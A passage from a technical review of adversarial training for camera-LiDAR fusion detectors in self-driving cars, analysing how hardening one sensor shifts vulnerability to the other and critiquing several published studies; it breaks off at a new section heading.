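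$$f = (\beta_1 z_1 + g_1 z_3) + (\beta_2 z_2 + g_2 z_3)$$

On clean data the two copies are equal, so the model's output depends only on $g_1 + g_2$. The model makes no errors as long as

$$g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$$

If $\beta_3 = 4$, the splits (2, 2), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (7, −3) give identical outputs on every clean frame, so clean testing cannot distinguish these models, although they rely on their sensors differently.

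Kim and Ghosh note that, in ordinary training, the standard least-squares solution divides the shared weight evenly, but deep networks may not. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe how a network learns slowly from its other inputs once one input is reliable enough. In their tests on videos with sound, the audio was easier to attack than the picture, both after ordinary training and after each of three existing robust training methods. These tests didn't involve driving, but they suggest that an even split is a poor default assumption for a camera-LiDAR detector.

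### What an attack costs under each split

For a detection-like task, Kim and Ghosh turn the model into a classifier that outputs "car" if $f$ is positive and "no car" if it is negative. As with the two-pixel toy detector, an attacker can lower a linear score by at most the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both sensors have the same budget $\varepsilon$ here, so the worst camera attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon(|\beta_1| + |g_1|)$ and the worst LiDAR attack by $\varepsilon(|\beta_2| + |g_2|)$.

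Take $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 4$:

| Shared weight (camera, LiDAR) | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 5ε | 1ε | 6ε |
| 3, 1 | 4ε | 2ε | 6ε |
| 2, 2 | 3ε | 3ε | 6ε |
| 0, 4 | 1ε | 5ε | 6ε |

Kim and Ghosh did not analyse training against one fixed sensor, but its effect follows directly from their model. Camera-only hardening minimises the damage from camera attacks, so it moves all the shared weight to the LiDAR. The damage from a camera attack falls to 1ε, the lowest possible without giving up colour, and the damage from a LiDAR attack rises to 5ε. If the clean model split the shared weight evenly, hardening the camera cuts the damage from camera attacks by two thirds and raises the damage from LiDAR attacks by the same amount. Wang and colleagues measured this effect, a cross-channel externality, in their fusion detectors.

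If all three quantities equal 1 for a van, its clean score is 6. With ε = 1.5, an attack on either sensor of the evenly split model lowers the score to 1.5, and the model still outputs "car". An attack on the LiDAR of the camera-hardened model lowers it to −1.5, and the model no longer detects the van.

Hardening the camera can reduce a model's LiDAR robustness by an amount that depends on how much the model relied on each sensor beforehand. A model that already drew all its shared weight from the LiDAR has no weight left to shift away from the camera, so its LiDAR robustness stays the same. A model that relied heavily on its camera can lose the most. The loss should therefore differ between detectors even when the training recipe is identical.

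Worst-single-source training minimises the larger of the camera and LiDAR columns, so it leads to the even split, with damage of 3ε from either sensor. When the private weights are unequal, it divides the shared weight unevenly to compensate. If the LiDAR's private weight $\beta_2$ were 3 instead of 1, the best split would be (3, 1), with damage of 4ε from either sensor.

### Joint training and the undecided split

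The last column of the table is the same in every row because, when the attacker has both sensors, moving shared weight from the camera to the LiDAR lowers the camera's part of the damage and raises the LiDAR's by the same amount. Joint training rules out splits like (7, −3), where the weights have opposite signs and the total damage is 12ε, but it doesn't favor any one split among those with no negative weight. It could finish at (2, 2) or at (0, 4), which is where camera-only hardening ends up.

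Kim and Ghosh state that if the private weights of the two sensors differ by no more than the size of the shared weight, ordinary joint adversarial training defends against single-sensor attacks as well as worst-single-source training. This is too strong, because the sensors in the example are perfectly balanced and a jointly trained model may still lose 5ε to a LiDAR attack when 3ε was achievable. The error seems to be in the last step of the proof. The best split requires equal damage from the two sensors, but the final formula leaves that requirement out, so every division of the shared weight appears optimal.

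The best split is always among those that joint training accepts, even when the sensors are badly unbalanced. With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 6$ and $\beta_3 = 4$, the best split for worst-single-source training is (4, 0), with damages of 5ε and 6ε. Joint training accepts that split, at a total of 11ε, but it also accepts (2, 2), which loses 8ε to a LiDAR attack. So the balance condition doesn't determine whether joint training is good enough.

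The indifference also depends on the two budgets being equal, which makes no physical sense for a camera and a LiDAR. Kim and Ghosh use one ε for both. Suppose instead that the camera's budget is 0.2 and the LiDAR's is 0.1, in whatever units the features have. The total damage from a joint attack is then

$$0.2\,(1 + g_1) + 0.1\,(1 + g_2)$$

and each unit of shared weight costs twice as much on the camera side. Joint training now has a strict preference for (0, 4), the camera-hardened model, where a camera attack costs 0.2 and a LiDAR attack costs 0.5. Worst-single-source training settles at (1, 3), where each costs 0.4. If the LiDAR's budget were slightly larger than the camera's, joint training would jump to the opposite corner, (4, 0), while the worst-single-source split would only shift a little past the middle.

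Brightness and distance have no common scale, so researchers have to pick the two budgets somewhat arbitrarily. In the linear model, their choice would decide which sensor receives all the shared weight. Kim and Ghosh write that the goal of balancing the damage between sensors doesn't depend on the type or level of noise. That may be true of the goal, but the split that achieves it does depend on the noise, as the move from (2, 2) to (1, 3) shows.

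Part of this carries over to deep networks, at least for small budgets. Zhang and colleagues approximate the effect of a small attack on any network using the slope of the loss. The approximate increase in loss is a sum with one term per input, and each term grows with the size of that input's gradient and with its budget. Training against a joint attack therefore penalises the network's total sensitivity, however it is divided among the sensors. But in a deep network this total isn't constant, so joint training can lower it in ways the linear model doesn't allow.

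### Two attackers outside the table

A detector trained against single-sensor attacks may also face an attacker who changes both sensors a little. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a linear classifier robust to each of two kinds of noise is also robust to mixtures of them, if the attacker must divide one budget between the two. The same arithmetic applies to sensors. In the evenly split model, using half the budget on the camera and half on the LiDAR shifts the output by 1.5ε + 1.5ε = 3ε, no more than using the full budget on either sensor alone. An attacker with the full budget on both sensors shifts it by 6ε, however the shared weight is split.

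The other attacker bolts a box to the van's roof, as in a shared-object attack. If the box shifts both copies of $z_3$ by ε in the same direction, the damage through the shared information is $\varepsilon(g_1 + g_2) = 4\varepsilon$ for every split that keeps clean accuracy. Moving weight between sensors doesn't reduce this damage, since both sensors record the same misleading object. A detector could reduce it only by relying less on the shared information, which would lower its clean accuracy.

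### Random noise gives a different answer

Kim and Ghosh's theory mostly concerns random noise, where joint training no longer leaves the split of the shared weight open but produces the wrong one. Suppose the model predicts a number, the loss is squared error, and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ affects every input of one sensor. The expected error is $\sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + g_1^2)$ when the camera is corrupted and $\sigma^2(\beta_2^2 + g_2^2)$ when the LiDAR is corrupted. Because the weights are squared, concentrating them adds more error than spreading them, so it helps to spread the shared weight across the sensors.

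When both sensors are noisy at once, their errors add, and the total is smallest when $g_1 = g_2 = \beta_3/2$, whatever the private weights are. For example, if $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = 3$, the even split (1.5, 1.5) gives an error of 3.25σ² when only the camera is noisy and 6.25σ² when only the LiDAR is. The LiDAR error is larger because the LiDAR has the larger private weight, and joint training does not adjust the split to compensate.

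Worst-single-source training does. When neither private weight dominates, Kim and Ghosh's solution is

$$g_1 = \frac{\beta_3}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\beta_2^2 - \beta_1^2}{\beta_3^2}\right), \qquad g_2 = \beta_3 - g_1$$

which here gives $g_1 = 1.5 \times (1 + 3/9) = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$. Both errors are now 5σ², so the worst case has fallen by a fifth. If one private weight is large enough, the formula no longer applies and the other sensor takes all the shared weight. With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 3$ and $\beta_3 = 2$, for instance, the best split is (2, 0), and the worst error is 9σ², all of it from the LiDAR's private information.

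Some attackers behave like random noise in this respect. The indifference of joint adversarial training comes from limiting each pixel or coordinate separately, the kind of budget that Wang and colleagues use. Yang, Wei and colleagues instead limit the attack's total length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, across both inputs. For a classifier that concatenates features from two inputs, they prove that an attack must have at least this length to succeed:

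$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}}$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's clean margin, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ measure how strongly each input can move the decision. Each $\eta$ is the weight the classifier gives to an input's evidence, multiplied by how fast that evidence can change when the input does. If the attacker can change only the first input, the bound is $m/\eta_1$. The margin is the same for either input, so the one with the larger $\eta$ is the easier target. Yang, Wei and colleagues point out that a network may well rely more on an input that is informative on clean data but has features that are easy to move, which would make that input the weak point.

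In the linear model, $\eta_1^2 = \beta_1^2 + g_1^2$, which is the noise formula again, so joint training with a limit on total length favours the even split. That split is right for the first example, with private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 4, but wrong for the second, with private weights of 1 and 2. Joint training can thus give three different results (any split, one extreme, or the exact middle) depending only on how the budgets limit the attack.

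### From the loss to a training program

In a real detector nobody knows which weights carry the shared information, so an engineer can't simply set $g_1$ and $g_2$. Kim and Ghosh train the whole network and alternate between clean and corrupted batches, to protect clean accuracy. They compare three ways of making the corrupted batches:

- TrainASN adds noise to all sensors at once.
- TrainSSN corrupts each sensor in turn on the same batch, computes a loss for each, and updates the weights using only the largest.
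- TrainSSNAlt skips the comparison and corrupts a different sensor each time, so with two sensors the sequence is camera, clean, LiDAR, clean.

They tested these on KITTI with random noise and thinned-out data, but not with attacks. All three include clean batches, whereas Wang and colleagues' training formula has no clean term. A comparison of clean accuracy between the two studies would partly reflect this difference.

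TrainSSNAlt takes less computation than TrainSSN, but it isn't obvious that it minimises the same loss. A NeurIPS reviewer of Kim and Ghosh's *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) asked why an algorithm that ignores the maximum should work. After Kim and Ghosh replied, the reviewer noted that neither algorithm had a proof. Kim and Ghosh suggest that updating the whole network lets its internal features adapt, and that an indirect approach may be enough with only two sensors.

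In the linear model, taking turns amounts to minimising the average of the two single-sensor losses. For random noise, this average is smallest at the even split, so TrainSSNAlt would end up with the same worst error, 6.25σ², as training with noise on both sensors.

Averaging works much better under attack. In the classifier example, the two damages always add up to 6ε, but the classifier's loss rises increasingly fast as the score falls, so the average loss is higher for a lopsided split. For the van with a clean score of 6 and ε = 1, using the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, the two single-sensor losses add up to about 0.10 for the even split and 0.32 for the camera-hardened one. The joint training loss is 0.69 for both. In this model, taking turns gives the benefit of worst-single-source training with half the computation.

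In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained on the sum of the clean loss and the loss from attacking each input separately. They froze the feature extractors and updated only the fusion layers and an added network that flags which input disagrees with the others. They chose this partly because adversarial training of an entire fusion model takes a lot of computation and reduces clean accuracy. With the extractors frozen, training can change how much weight each sensor's features receive, but not how easily an attacker can alter those features.

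Research on several kinds of noise in a single image suggests that the choice between averaging and taking the maximum is less clear-cut in deep networks than in the linear model. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers both ways and found that defending against several kinds of noise usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with defending against one. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that either strategy can produce a model that resists some kinds of noise well and others badly, and that results vary between datasets. So a program that nominally minimises the worst-single-source loss may still leave one sensor weak.

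Maini and colleagues' remedy is a single attack that, at every step, tries a move of each kind and keeps whichever raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy against the worst of three kinds of noise from 40.6% to 47.0%. This method probably wouldn't help with sensors. The kinds of noise they combined overlap, so an attack can start as one kind and continue as another. A camera-only attack and a LiDAR-only attack share only the clean input, so switching sensors halfway means discarding all progress. The combined attack would nearly always stay with whichever sensor did more damage on the first step.

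### How the literature describes the proposal

Wang and colleagues describe Kim and Ghosh's work as a case for joint attacks in their introduction, before their joint-training results, and in their appendix on KITTI. But Kim and Ghosh's main proposal corrupts one sensor at a time, and they introduce joint noise mainly to show that it does worse. Their remark about balanced sensors, whose proof contains an error, is the only part of their theory that supports joint attacks. Wang and colleagues also credit Kim and Ghosh with showing that single-channel adversarial training may be ineffective, but none of Kim and Ghosh's algorithms attacks or corrupts one fixed sensor throughout.

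Because of this mistake, Wang and colleagues trained against joint attacks when they set out to test Kim and Ghosh's remedy, so their experiments contain no worst-single-source model. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 review, shift the credit again by saying that Wang's team proposed multi-channel adversarial training as the countermeasure to cross-channel externalities. They mention neither the other objective nor Wang and colleagues' finding that the joint one brought only slight gains.

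### A result the model cannot produce

Wang and colleagues report that hardening one sensor sometimes made a fusion detector less robust to attacks on that same sensor. This cannot happen in the linear model, because camera-only hardening minimises the damage from camera attacks over a set of weights that includes the original ones.

The same reasoning holds for any network, linear or not, as long as training finds the best weights. The original detector is one of the candidates, so a detector that does worse than it on the attack used in training can't be the minimum of the objective. The worse result must have another cause. Wang and colleagues trained with a single-step attack, which is weaker than the PGD attack they used in testing, and the detector may have fitted the training frames too closely. In addition, the training loss penalises misplaced boxes while the test reports mAP, and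 a change that improves one may harm the other.

Hardening may also reduce clean accuracy, a possibility the linear model excludes by design because it covers only models that make no errors on clean data. Suppose a detector scores 40% mAP on clean data and 25% under a camera attack, and hardening changes these figures to 30% and 22%. The attack now lowers mAP by 8 points instead of 15, so the detector has become less sensitive to its camera, but it scores lower under attack than before.

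## What happens when only one sensor is hardened

When Wang and colleagues hardened one sensor of a fusion detector, the detector usually became easier to fool through the other sensor and, in several cases, through the hardened sensor too. Their results, published at a computer vision conference in January 2022, come from small test sets and a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, so how far they apply to other detectors depends on why the hardening backfired.

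### Four detectors and four kinds of training

Wang and colleagues built four versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws 2D boxes on an image in a single pass. One uses early fusion, one uses late fusion, one receives only the colour image, and one receives only the depth and distance maps made from the LiDAR points. All four detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The team chose 2D detection because the same design can run on either sensor or both, which makes the comparison with single-sensor detectors fair.

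The Waymo experiments used only the front camera, with a tenth of the frames for training and 202 frames for testing, one from each validation sequence. The detectors started from random weights because weights learned from photographs might have biased them towards the camera. The unhardened detectors trained for 300 epochs and the hardened ones for 25, with a learning rate that peaked 40% of the way through. A conventional schedule for the hardened detectors took much longer and made them no more robust. It is unclear from the paper whether hardening started from the trained unhardened detectors or from random weights.

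Each detector was hardened against one of four single-sensor attacks, which perturbed the whole image, the parts of the image inside cars' bounding boxes, the whole point cloud, or the points inside cars' boxes. The budgets were ε = 2 in pixel intensity for images and γ = 0.3 metres for LiDAR points, and each training attack took one step from a random start. The LiDAR attack moved the points, so the depth map had to be rebuilt after every change. Testing used PGD with varying budgets, which gave a curve of mAP against attack strength for each detector.

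Hardening lowered clean mAP in every case with a reported figure. In this table, a dash marks a combination that was not run or has no reported numerical score.

| Detector | Unhardened | Whole image | Image, cars only | Whole point cloud | Points, cars only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, Waymo | 0.361 | 0.200 | – | 0.301 | 0.338 |
| Late fusion, Waymo | 0.350 | – | – | 0.295 | 0.331 |
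| Image only, KITTI | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 | – | – |
| LiDAR only, KITTI | 0.323 | – | – | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Early fusion, KITTI | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Late fusion, KITTI | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| AVOD, KITTI | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.699 |

The KITTI runs started from the corresponding Waymo weights, and the team tested attacks on 118 KITTI frames. AVOD's scores cover cars only, so they are not comparable with the YOLO scores.

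### Hardening the camera

Training on full-image attacks lowered early fusion's clean mAP on Waymo by 45%, from 0.361 to 0.200, with almost no benefit. Under full-image PGD, the hardened detector scored below the unhardened one at every attack strength except the highest, where all the detectors did badly. Because the hardened detector starts lower, it can overtake the unhardened one only after the attack has cut that detector's score nearly in half, when neither is accurate enough to be much use in a car.

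Late fusion did become more robust with this training, but only against full-image attacks. Before hardening, it was much weaker than early fusion under those attacks, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards the two were about equal.

On KITTI, training on attacks confined to cars' bounding boxes reduced early fusion's clean mAP by 8%, compared with 14% for full-image attacks. But training on box-restricted attacks added little robustness against either kind of attack. Detectors trained on full-image attacks were not much more robust to those attacks than detectors trained on box-restricted ones, and they did much worse under box-restricted attacks.

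Hardening worked more as intended on image-only detectors, making them more robust to full-image attacks up to a budget of about ε = 5. Their clean performance fell about as much as that of the fusion detectors, or less. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is specific to sensor fusion. Their own KITTI results complicate that interpretation, because full-image training reduced clean mAP by 22% for the image-only detector, 14% for early fusion and 10% for late fusion.

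Oversized boxes may help explain why the clean score fell so far. In one example picture from Wang and colleagues, the late fusion detector drew a box far larger than the car after full-image training. A box 30% wider and 30% taller than it should be contains the whole car, but the overlap is only 1/1.69, or 0.59, so a strict cut-off of 0.7 would count the car as missed. Since the training attacks targeted box position, the detector may have learned to draw larger boxes as a hedge. Wang and colleagues, who call the effect adversarial overfitting, point out that such a box is safe because it includes the car, but a planner needs to know where the car ends.

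Hardening looked better against an attacker who can't see inside the detector. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues computed an attack on the image-only detector and applied it to the early-fusion detector. Early fusion withstood this transferred attack clearly better after both detectors had gone through full-image training. Because both detectors had changed, the improvement may only mean that attacks computed on the hardened image-only detector transfer less well. LiDAR hardening brought no such improvement. Training early fusion on transferred image attacks severely reduced its accuracy on clean data.

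### Hardening the LiDAR

Adversarial training on LiDAR worked better, at least against attacks on the whole point cloud. It made early fusion clearly more robust to these attacks, whether the training attacks covered all the points or only those on cars.

Against attacks confined to cars' boxes, every hardened detector did worse than the unhardened one, and training on the whole point cloud hurt performance most. The unhardened detectors drew 2D boxes on an image, and shifting a car's points by a few tens of centimetres barely affected them, so hardening lowered clean accuracy with little weakness to repair. This is the less encouraging of the two results because the box-restricted attack is closer to what a real attacker could do.

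Clean mAP also fell less than it did with adversarial training on the camera. Training on the whole point cloud reduced early fusion's clean mAP on Waymo by 17%, and training on cars' points reduced it by 6%.

### The damage to the other sensor

To measure the cross-channel externality, Wang and colleagues hardened one sensor and then attacked the other.

Hardening only the camera weakened detectors against attacks on the other sensor more than hardening only the LiDAR did. Wang and colleagues report a "dramatic" loss of robustness to both kinds of LiDAR attack in detectors trained on full-image attacks, with late-fusion detectors generally losing more than early-fusion ones. Training on box-restricted image attacks caused a smaller but still noticeable loss. LiDAR hardening also usually made detectors less robust to image attacks.

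Late fusion trained on box-restricted LiDAR attacks was the exception, performing essentially the same under image attacks as the unhardened detector. This may be partly because the training was the mildest in the study, lowering late fusion's clean mAP by only 0.019. The separate feature extractors may also have helped, since the image extractor saw only clean images during training. But if so, late fusion should also have had a small externality when trained on image attacks and tested on LiDAR attacks, and there it did worse than early fusion.

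Wang and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects as curves without listing the values, but the clean scores account for part of each gap. As a LiDAR attack becomes very weak, the gap between a camera-hardened detector and an unhardened one shrinks to the gap on clean data, which is 0.161 for early fusion. For image attacks on LiDAR-hardened early fusion, the corresponding gap is 0.060 after training on the whole point cloud and 0.023 after training on cars' points. These gaps follow the same order as the reported externalities, which are worst for full-image training and mildest for box-restricted LiDAR training.

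That makes it unclear what the externality consists of. Suppose a LiDAR attack lowers any early fusion detector's mAP by a fifth. The unhardened detector falls from 0.361 to 0.289, and the camera-hardened one from 0.200 to 0.160. The camera-hardened detector is far worse under attack because it was less accurate to begin with, not because it became more sensitive to its LiDAR. The distinction matters to engineers because a general loss of accuracy and a shift of reliance onto the LiDAR call for different remedies, and attacked mAP alone doesn't distinguish between them. Dividing each detector's attacked score by its clean score would be a first step toward separating the two.

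### AVOD and the appendix

The pattern was cleaner on KITTI with AVOD, the older detector that turns LiDAR points into a bird's-eye-view map. When Wang and colleagues hardened either sensor alone, AVOD became slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. The linear model predicts this when training moves shared weight away from the attacked sensor.

The paper's main text reports that single-sensor training often reduces robustness on the sensor it targets, but the appendix concludes that training on a sensor, alone or together with the other, can protect that sensor, and that only joint training protects the detector as a whole. Each statement holds for some of the detectors. The YOLO results on KITTI mostly repeated those on Waymo, so the appendix's conclusion fits AVOD better than it fits YOLO.

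AVOD differed from the YOLO detectors in several ways that could have affected the results. It was extremely vulnerable before hardening, so it had more room for improvement. The team trained it against half the LiDAR budget and used a conventional learning-rate schedule because its learning rate was already very low. It detects one class rather than three. The gains were still slight, and LiDAR hardening reduced its clean mAP by 12%.

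### Hardening detectors that have only one sensor

If hardening harms a detector that has only one sensor, the cause can't be a shift in reliance to another sensor. There is more evidence on single-sensor detectors than on fusion models. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2026 that defence research in autonomous driving still focuses mainly on single-sensor models.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, hardened eight LiDAR-only detectors on KITTI against three attacks: moving points by up to 10 centimetres, deleting 2% of them, and adding 164 new ones. A selection of their mAP scores, in per cent:

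| Detector and attack | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, points moved | 67.22 | 64.69 | 4.90 | 47.16 |
| Voxel R-CNN, points moved | 74.36 | 73.19 | 59.67 | 69.71 |
| SECOND, points moved | 69.64 | 65.62 | 49.30 | 84.99 |
| SECOND, points deleted | 69.64 | 69.34 | 47.30 | 56.80 |
| 3DSSD, points added | 71.48 | 36.00 | 59.23 | 35.96 |
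| PointRCNN, points added | 72.62 | 36.93 | 56.80 | 30.35 |

Hardening made all eight detectors more robust to attacks that move LiDAR points, and none lost more than about four points of clean mAP. This is a much better trade-off than Wang and colleagues got from LiDAR training, though the budget was a third of theirs and the detectors were different.

However, SECOND's score of 84.99 under attack is suspiciously high, 19 points above the hardened detector's 65.62 on clean data. An attacker can always leave the points unchanged, so an effective attack should never raise the score. The score probably rose because the attack uses the true boxes to decide where to move the points, and a network trained on thousands of such examples can learn to infer the box positions from the pattern of movements. Image researchers call this label leaking. Two more of the eight detectors, PDV and Part-A²,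 also scored higher under attack than on clean data. Their gains mostly reflect this artefact, while the gains for PointPillars and Voxel R-CNN look more genuine.

The last two rows are the most relevant to the fusion results. Training on added points halved the clean mAP of 3DSSD and PointRCNN, and both did far worse under that same attack than they had without the training. Hardening can therefore make a detector more vulnerable to the attack it trained on even when it has only one sensor, which is evidence against the idea that fusion itself is to blame. Both detectors process raw points directly, while the six that first sort points into a grid lost little or no clean mAP from the same training.

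Zhang, Hou and Yuan reduced the damage by adding the clean loss back into training and adjusting the balance between the two losses during training. PointRCNN then scored 63.14 on clean data and 54.54 under attack. That was still slightly worse under attack than no hardening, but far better than 30.35. For PDV under moved points, adding the two losses with equal weight lowered the attacked score from 87.61 to 72.48, just below the clean score of 73.59, so the clean examples also seem to have reduced the leak. Wang and colleagues' objective does not include a clean loss.

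More recent work shows that different LiDAR detectors need hardening against different attacks. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports that, on nuScenes, shifting points cut the car AP of CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, by 66%, while adding points cut it by 4%. For PointPillars, shifting points cut car AP by 10% and adding points cut it by 85%. Training CenterPoint on added points would therefore target the attack that hurts it much less.

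The different jobs may even conflict. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated roadside laser attacks on Waymo recordings, either inserting a phantom car into the point cloud or erasing a real car's points. Across nine detectors, those that coped better with erased cars tended to be worse at rejecting phantom ones, and a straight-line fit between the two rankings explained 87% of the variation. They attribute the weakness to phantoms to the routine practice of pasting objects from other recordings into training scenes, which may teach detectors to accept phantoms too. The study compared different detectors rather than one detector before and after hardening, so this is only a hint that an externality can arise within a single channel.

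### Camera-only detectors and the attack they trained on

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested a hardened camera-only detector against a simulated physical attack. They designed a cylinder two metres tall and 30 centimetres in radius, and optimised its shape and colours so that a detector would miss or misplace the cars beside it. The same cylinder had to work across all the nuScenes training scenes. They placed it 10 centimetres from a car's rear corner and let nearer objects hide parts of it, as they would in reality.

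They targeted BEVDet, which builds a bird's-eye-view map from six camera images. To harden it, they replaced 10% of the training images with PGD examples (20 steps, ε = 8 on the 255-level brightness scale) and fine-tuned it for two epochs. They then tested the original and hardened detectors with an adversarial cylinder beside the cars, and with a plain grey one to account for the view the cylinder blocks.

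| mAP | Standard BEVDet | Hardened BEVDet |
|---|---|---|
| No cylinder | 0.3086 | 0.2835 |
| Grey cylinder | 0.2754 | 0.2514 |
| Adversarial cylinder | 0.1597 | 0.1764 |

The adversarial colours and shape still reduced the hardened detector's mAP by 30%, compared with 42% for the standard one. At a lenient overlap cut-off of 0.3, the attack hid 35% of nearby cars from the hardened detector and 45% from the standard one. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack gets past simple defences. That is fair, although this defence did weaken the attack. It lowered mAP by 0.025 on clean roads and raised it by 0.017 on roads with the cylinder, which is a poor trade unless such cylinders are common.

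The protection is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues optimised the cylinder against the standard detector, not the hardened one. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested a different defence, rotating the point cloud before detection, and found that it raised the share of clean mAP that PointPillars kept under attack from 7% to 60%. When the attacker took the rotation into account, the share fell to 8%.

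*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports a much better result for the camera-only detector BEVFormer-base. In the CARLA driving simulator, an adversarial paint pattern on a car cut the detector's vehicle AP from 0.618 with ordinary paint to 0.191. The detector was then fine-tuned on 500 images of the camouflaged car, taken from different camera positions than those in the test. Its AP on the camouflaged car rose to 0.615.

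Recovery varied between models. BEVFormer-small rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 before the attack. LSS, which labels areas of the bird's-eye-view map instead of drawing boxes, reached 0.614 on the camouflaged car, higher than the 0.509 it had scored on the unpainted one. It therefore learned something besides resistance from the 500 images, perhaps what cars look like in this simulator. The paper gives no scores for ordinary cars after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether performance on them fell.

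SABER trained its detector on pixel noise and then tested it against an adversarial object, whereas the camouflage study trained and tested its detectors on the same paint pattern. The second test is much easier because the detectors could learn to recognise that one pattern as "car". An attacker could then design a different pattern, which is why full adversarial training generates new attacks at every step. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports a similar recovery for networks that locate a vehicle from its LiDAR scans, which came close to their original results under the same region-hiding attack after training on 1,000 attacked samples. None of these studies hardened one sensor of a fusion detector and then attacked the other, so the externalities that Wang and colleagues measured have not yet been tested on newer detectors.

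### An easy solution that training missed

Wang and colleagues' LiDAR-only detector scored 0.238 on clean Waymo data, and no image attack can affect it. An early-fusion detector whose first-layer weights for the three colour values are zero is almost the same detector. Yet early fusion trained on full-image attacks scored 0.200 on clean data. It could have been both more accurate and immune to every image attack if it had learned to ignore its camera.

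On KITTI, adversarial training on LiDAR alone also left both fusion detectors worse than a detector that used only images. After this training, they scored between 0.398 and 0.417 on clean data, while the image-only detector, which no LiDAR attack can affect, scored 0.441.

These comparisons are not conclusive, because training minimises a loss rather than mAP, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher mAP. Still, it is hard to explain the gaps as performance lost in exchange for robustness. They suggest that training fell well short of the best detector it could have found, and that Wang and colleagues' scores don't mark the limit of what single-sensor adversarial training can achieve.

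They also cast doubt on whether shifted reliance fully explains the YOLO results. If camera hardening had shifted early fusion's reliance onto the LiDAR, the detector should have withstood moderate-strength image attacks better, and it did not. The larger externality from camera hardening does fit the theory, since 2D detection relies more on the camera and so has more reliance to shift. But camera hardening also reduced clean accuracy the most, which would produce the same pattern. Other results fit shifted reliance better. After camera hardening, late fusion became more robust to full-image attacks and less robust to LiDAR attacks. After LiDAR hardening, early fusion became more robust to full-LiDAR attacks and generally less robust to image attacks. AVOD followed this pattern whichever sensor was hardened.

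A direct test would feed a detector the image from one frame and the LiDAR points from another, before and after hardening. If hardening the camera shifts reliance to LiDAR, a mismatched image should do less harm afterwards and mismatched points should do more. The best subjects would be detectors with known differences, and BEVFusion and DeepInteraction are candidates. Cui and colleagues attacked both but kept their weights frozen and hardened neither. Under the linear model, camera hardening would reduce LiDAR robustness more in whichever detector had put more shared weight on its camera.

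### Telling the other explanations apart

Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that full-image attacks are unrealistic and make detectors trained on them too cautious. The oversized boxes support this, as does the smaller loss of clean accuracy under box-restricted training. However, an attack confined to cars' boxes changes far fewer pixels, so it is also weaker, and training on weaker attacks generally reduces clean accuracy less, regardless of which part of the image they change. To separate the two explanations, an engineer could shrink the full-image budget until the attack hurts the unhardened detector as much as the box-restricted attack does, then train a detector on each. If full-image training still reduced clean accuracy more, the cause would be the attacks on the background.

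The results don't closely match catastrophic overfitting, a known risk of the single-step attacks the team used in training. The networks that collapsed in Wong and colleagues' tests kept their clean accuracy, whereas the YOLO detectors lost theirs, and several became more robust to PGD, including late fusion under full-image attacks and early fusion under full-LiDAR ones. A partial or temporary collapse in some runs remains possible, particularly for LiDAR, because moving a point can abruptly change which pixels take their depth from it, and a single gradient step can't anticipate those jumps. Logging single-step and PGD scores after every epoch would show whether this happened, as would training one set of detectors with multi-step PGD.

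The remaining explanation is insufficient training, which has the most circumstantial support. Full-image training reduced early fusion's clean mAP by 45% on Waymo, where the detectors started from random weights, and by 14% on KITTI, where they started from weights already trained on Waymo. Learning from random weights on a tenth of the frames is already hard, and altering every image makes it harder. However, LiDAR training reduced early fusion's clean mAP by 17% on both datasets, so starting from trained weights did not help in every case. The datasets also differ in other respects, and the robustness results on KITTI mostly matched those on Waymo despite the smaller drop in clean mAP.

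Early fusion's LiDAR result on KITTI supports the same conclusion. The unhardened detector seemed to make little use of its LiDAR there, so training it on LiDAR attacks should have barely reduced its accuracy, but the detector lost a sixth of it. Something in the training run other than the attack may have been responsible, such as the short schedule or the rising learning rate.

Wang and colleagues could check this with one control run that trains the same detectors on clean data for the same 25 epochs, with the same learning-rate schedule. If clean mAP fell by a similar amount, much of the apparent drop from hardening, and part of the externality, would come from the schedule. The run would also take less compute than any of the hardened ones, since it needs no attacks.

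## What happens when both sensors are attacked in training

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, joint adversarial training undid much of the harm caused by hardening one sensor, but most of the detectors ended up little more robust than detectors with no hardening. Kim and Ghosh (2019), using random noise, and Tu and colleagues (2021), using a simulated object on a car's roof, reported much larger gains on driving data. The three teams disturbed the input in such different ways that their scores are not comparable, and none of them tested every kind of training.

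### Joint attacks on the YOLO detectors

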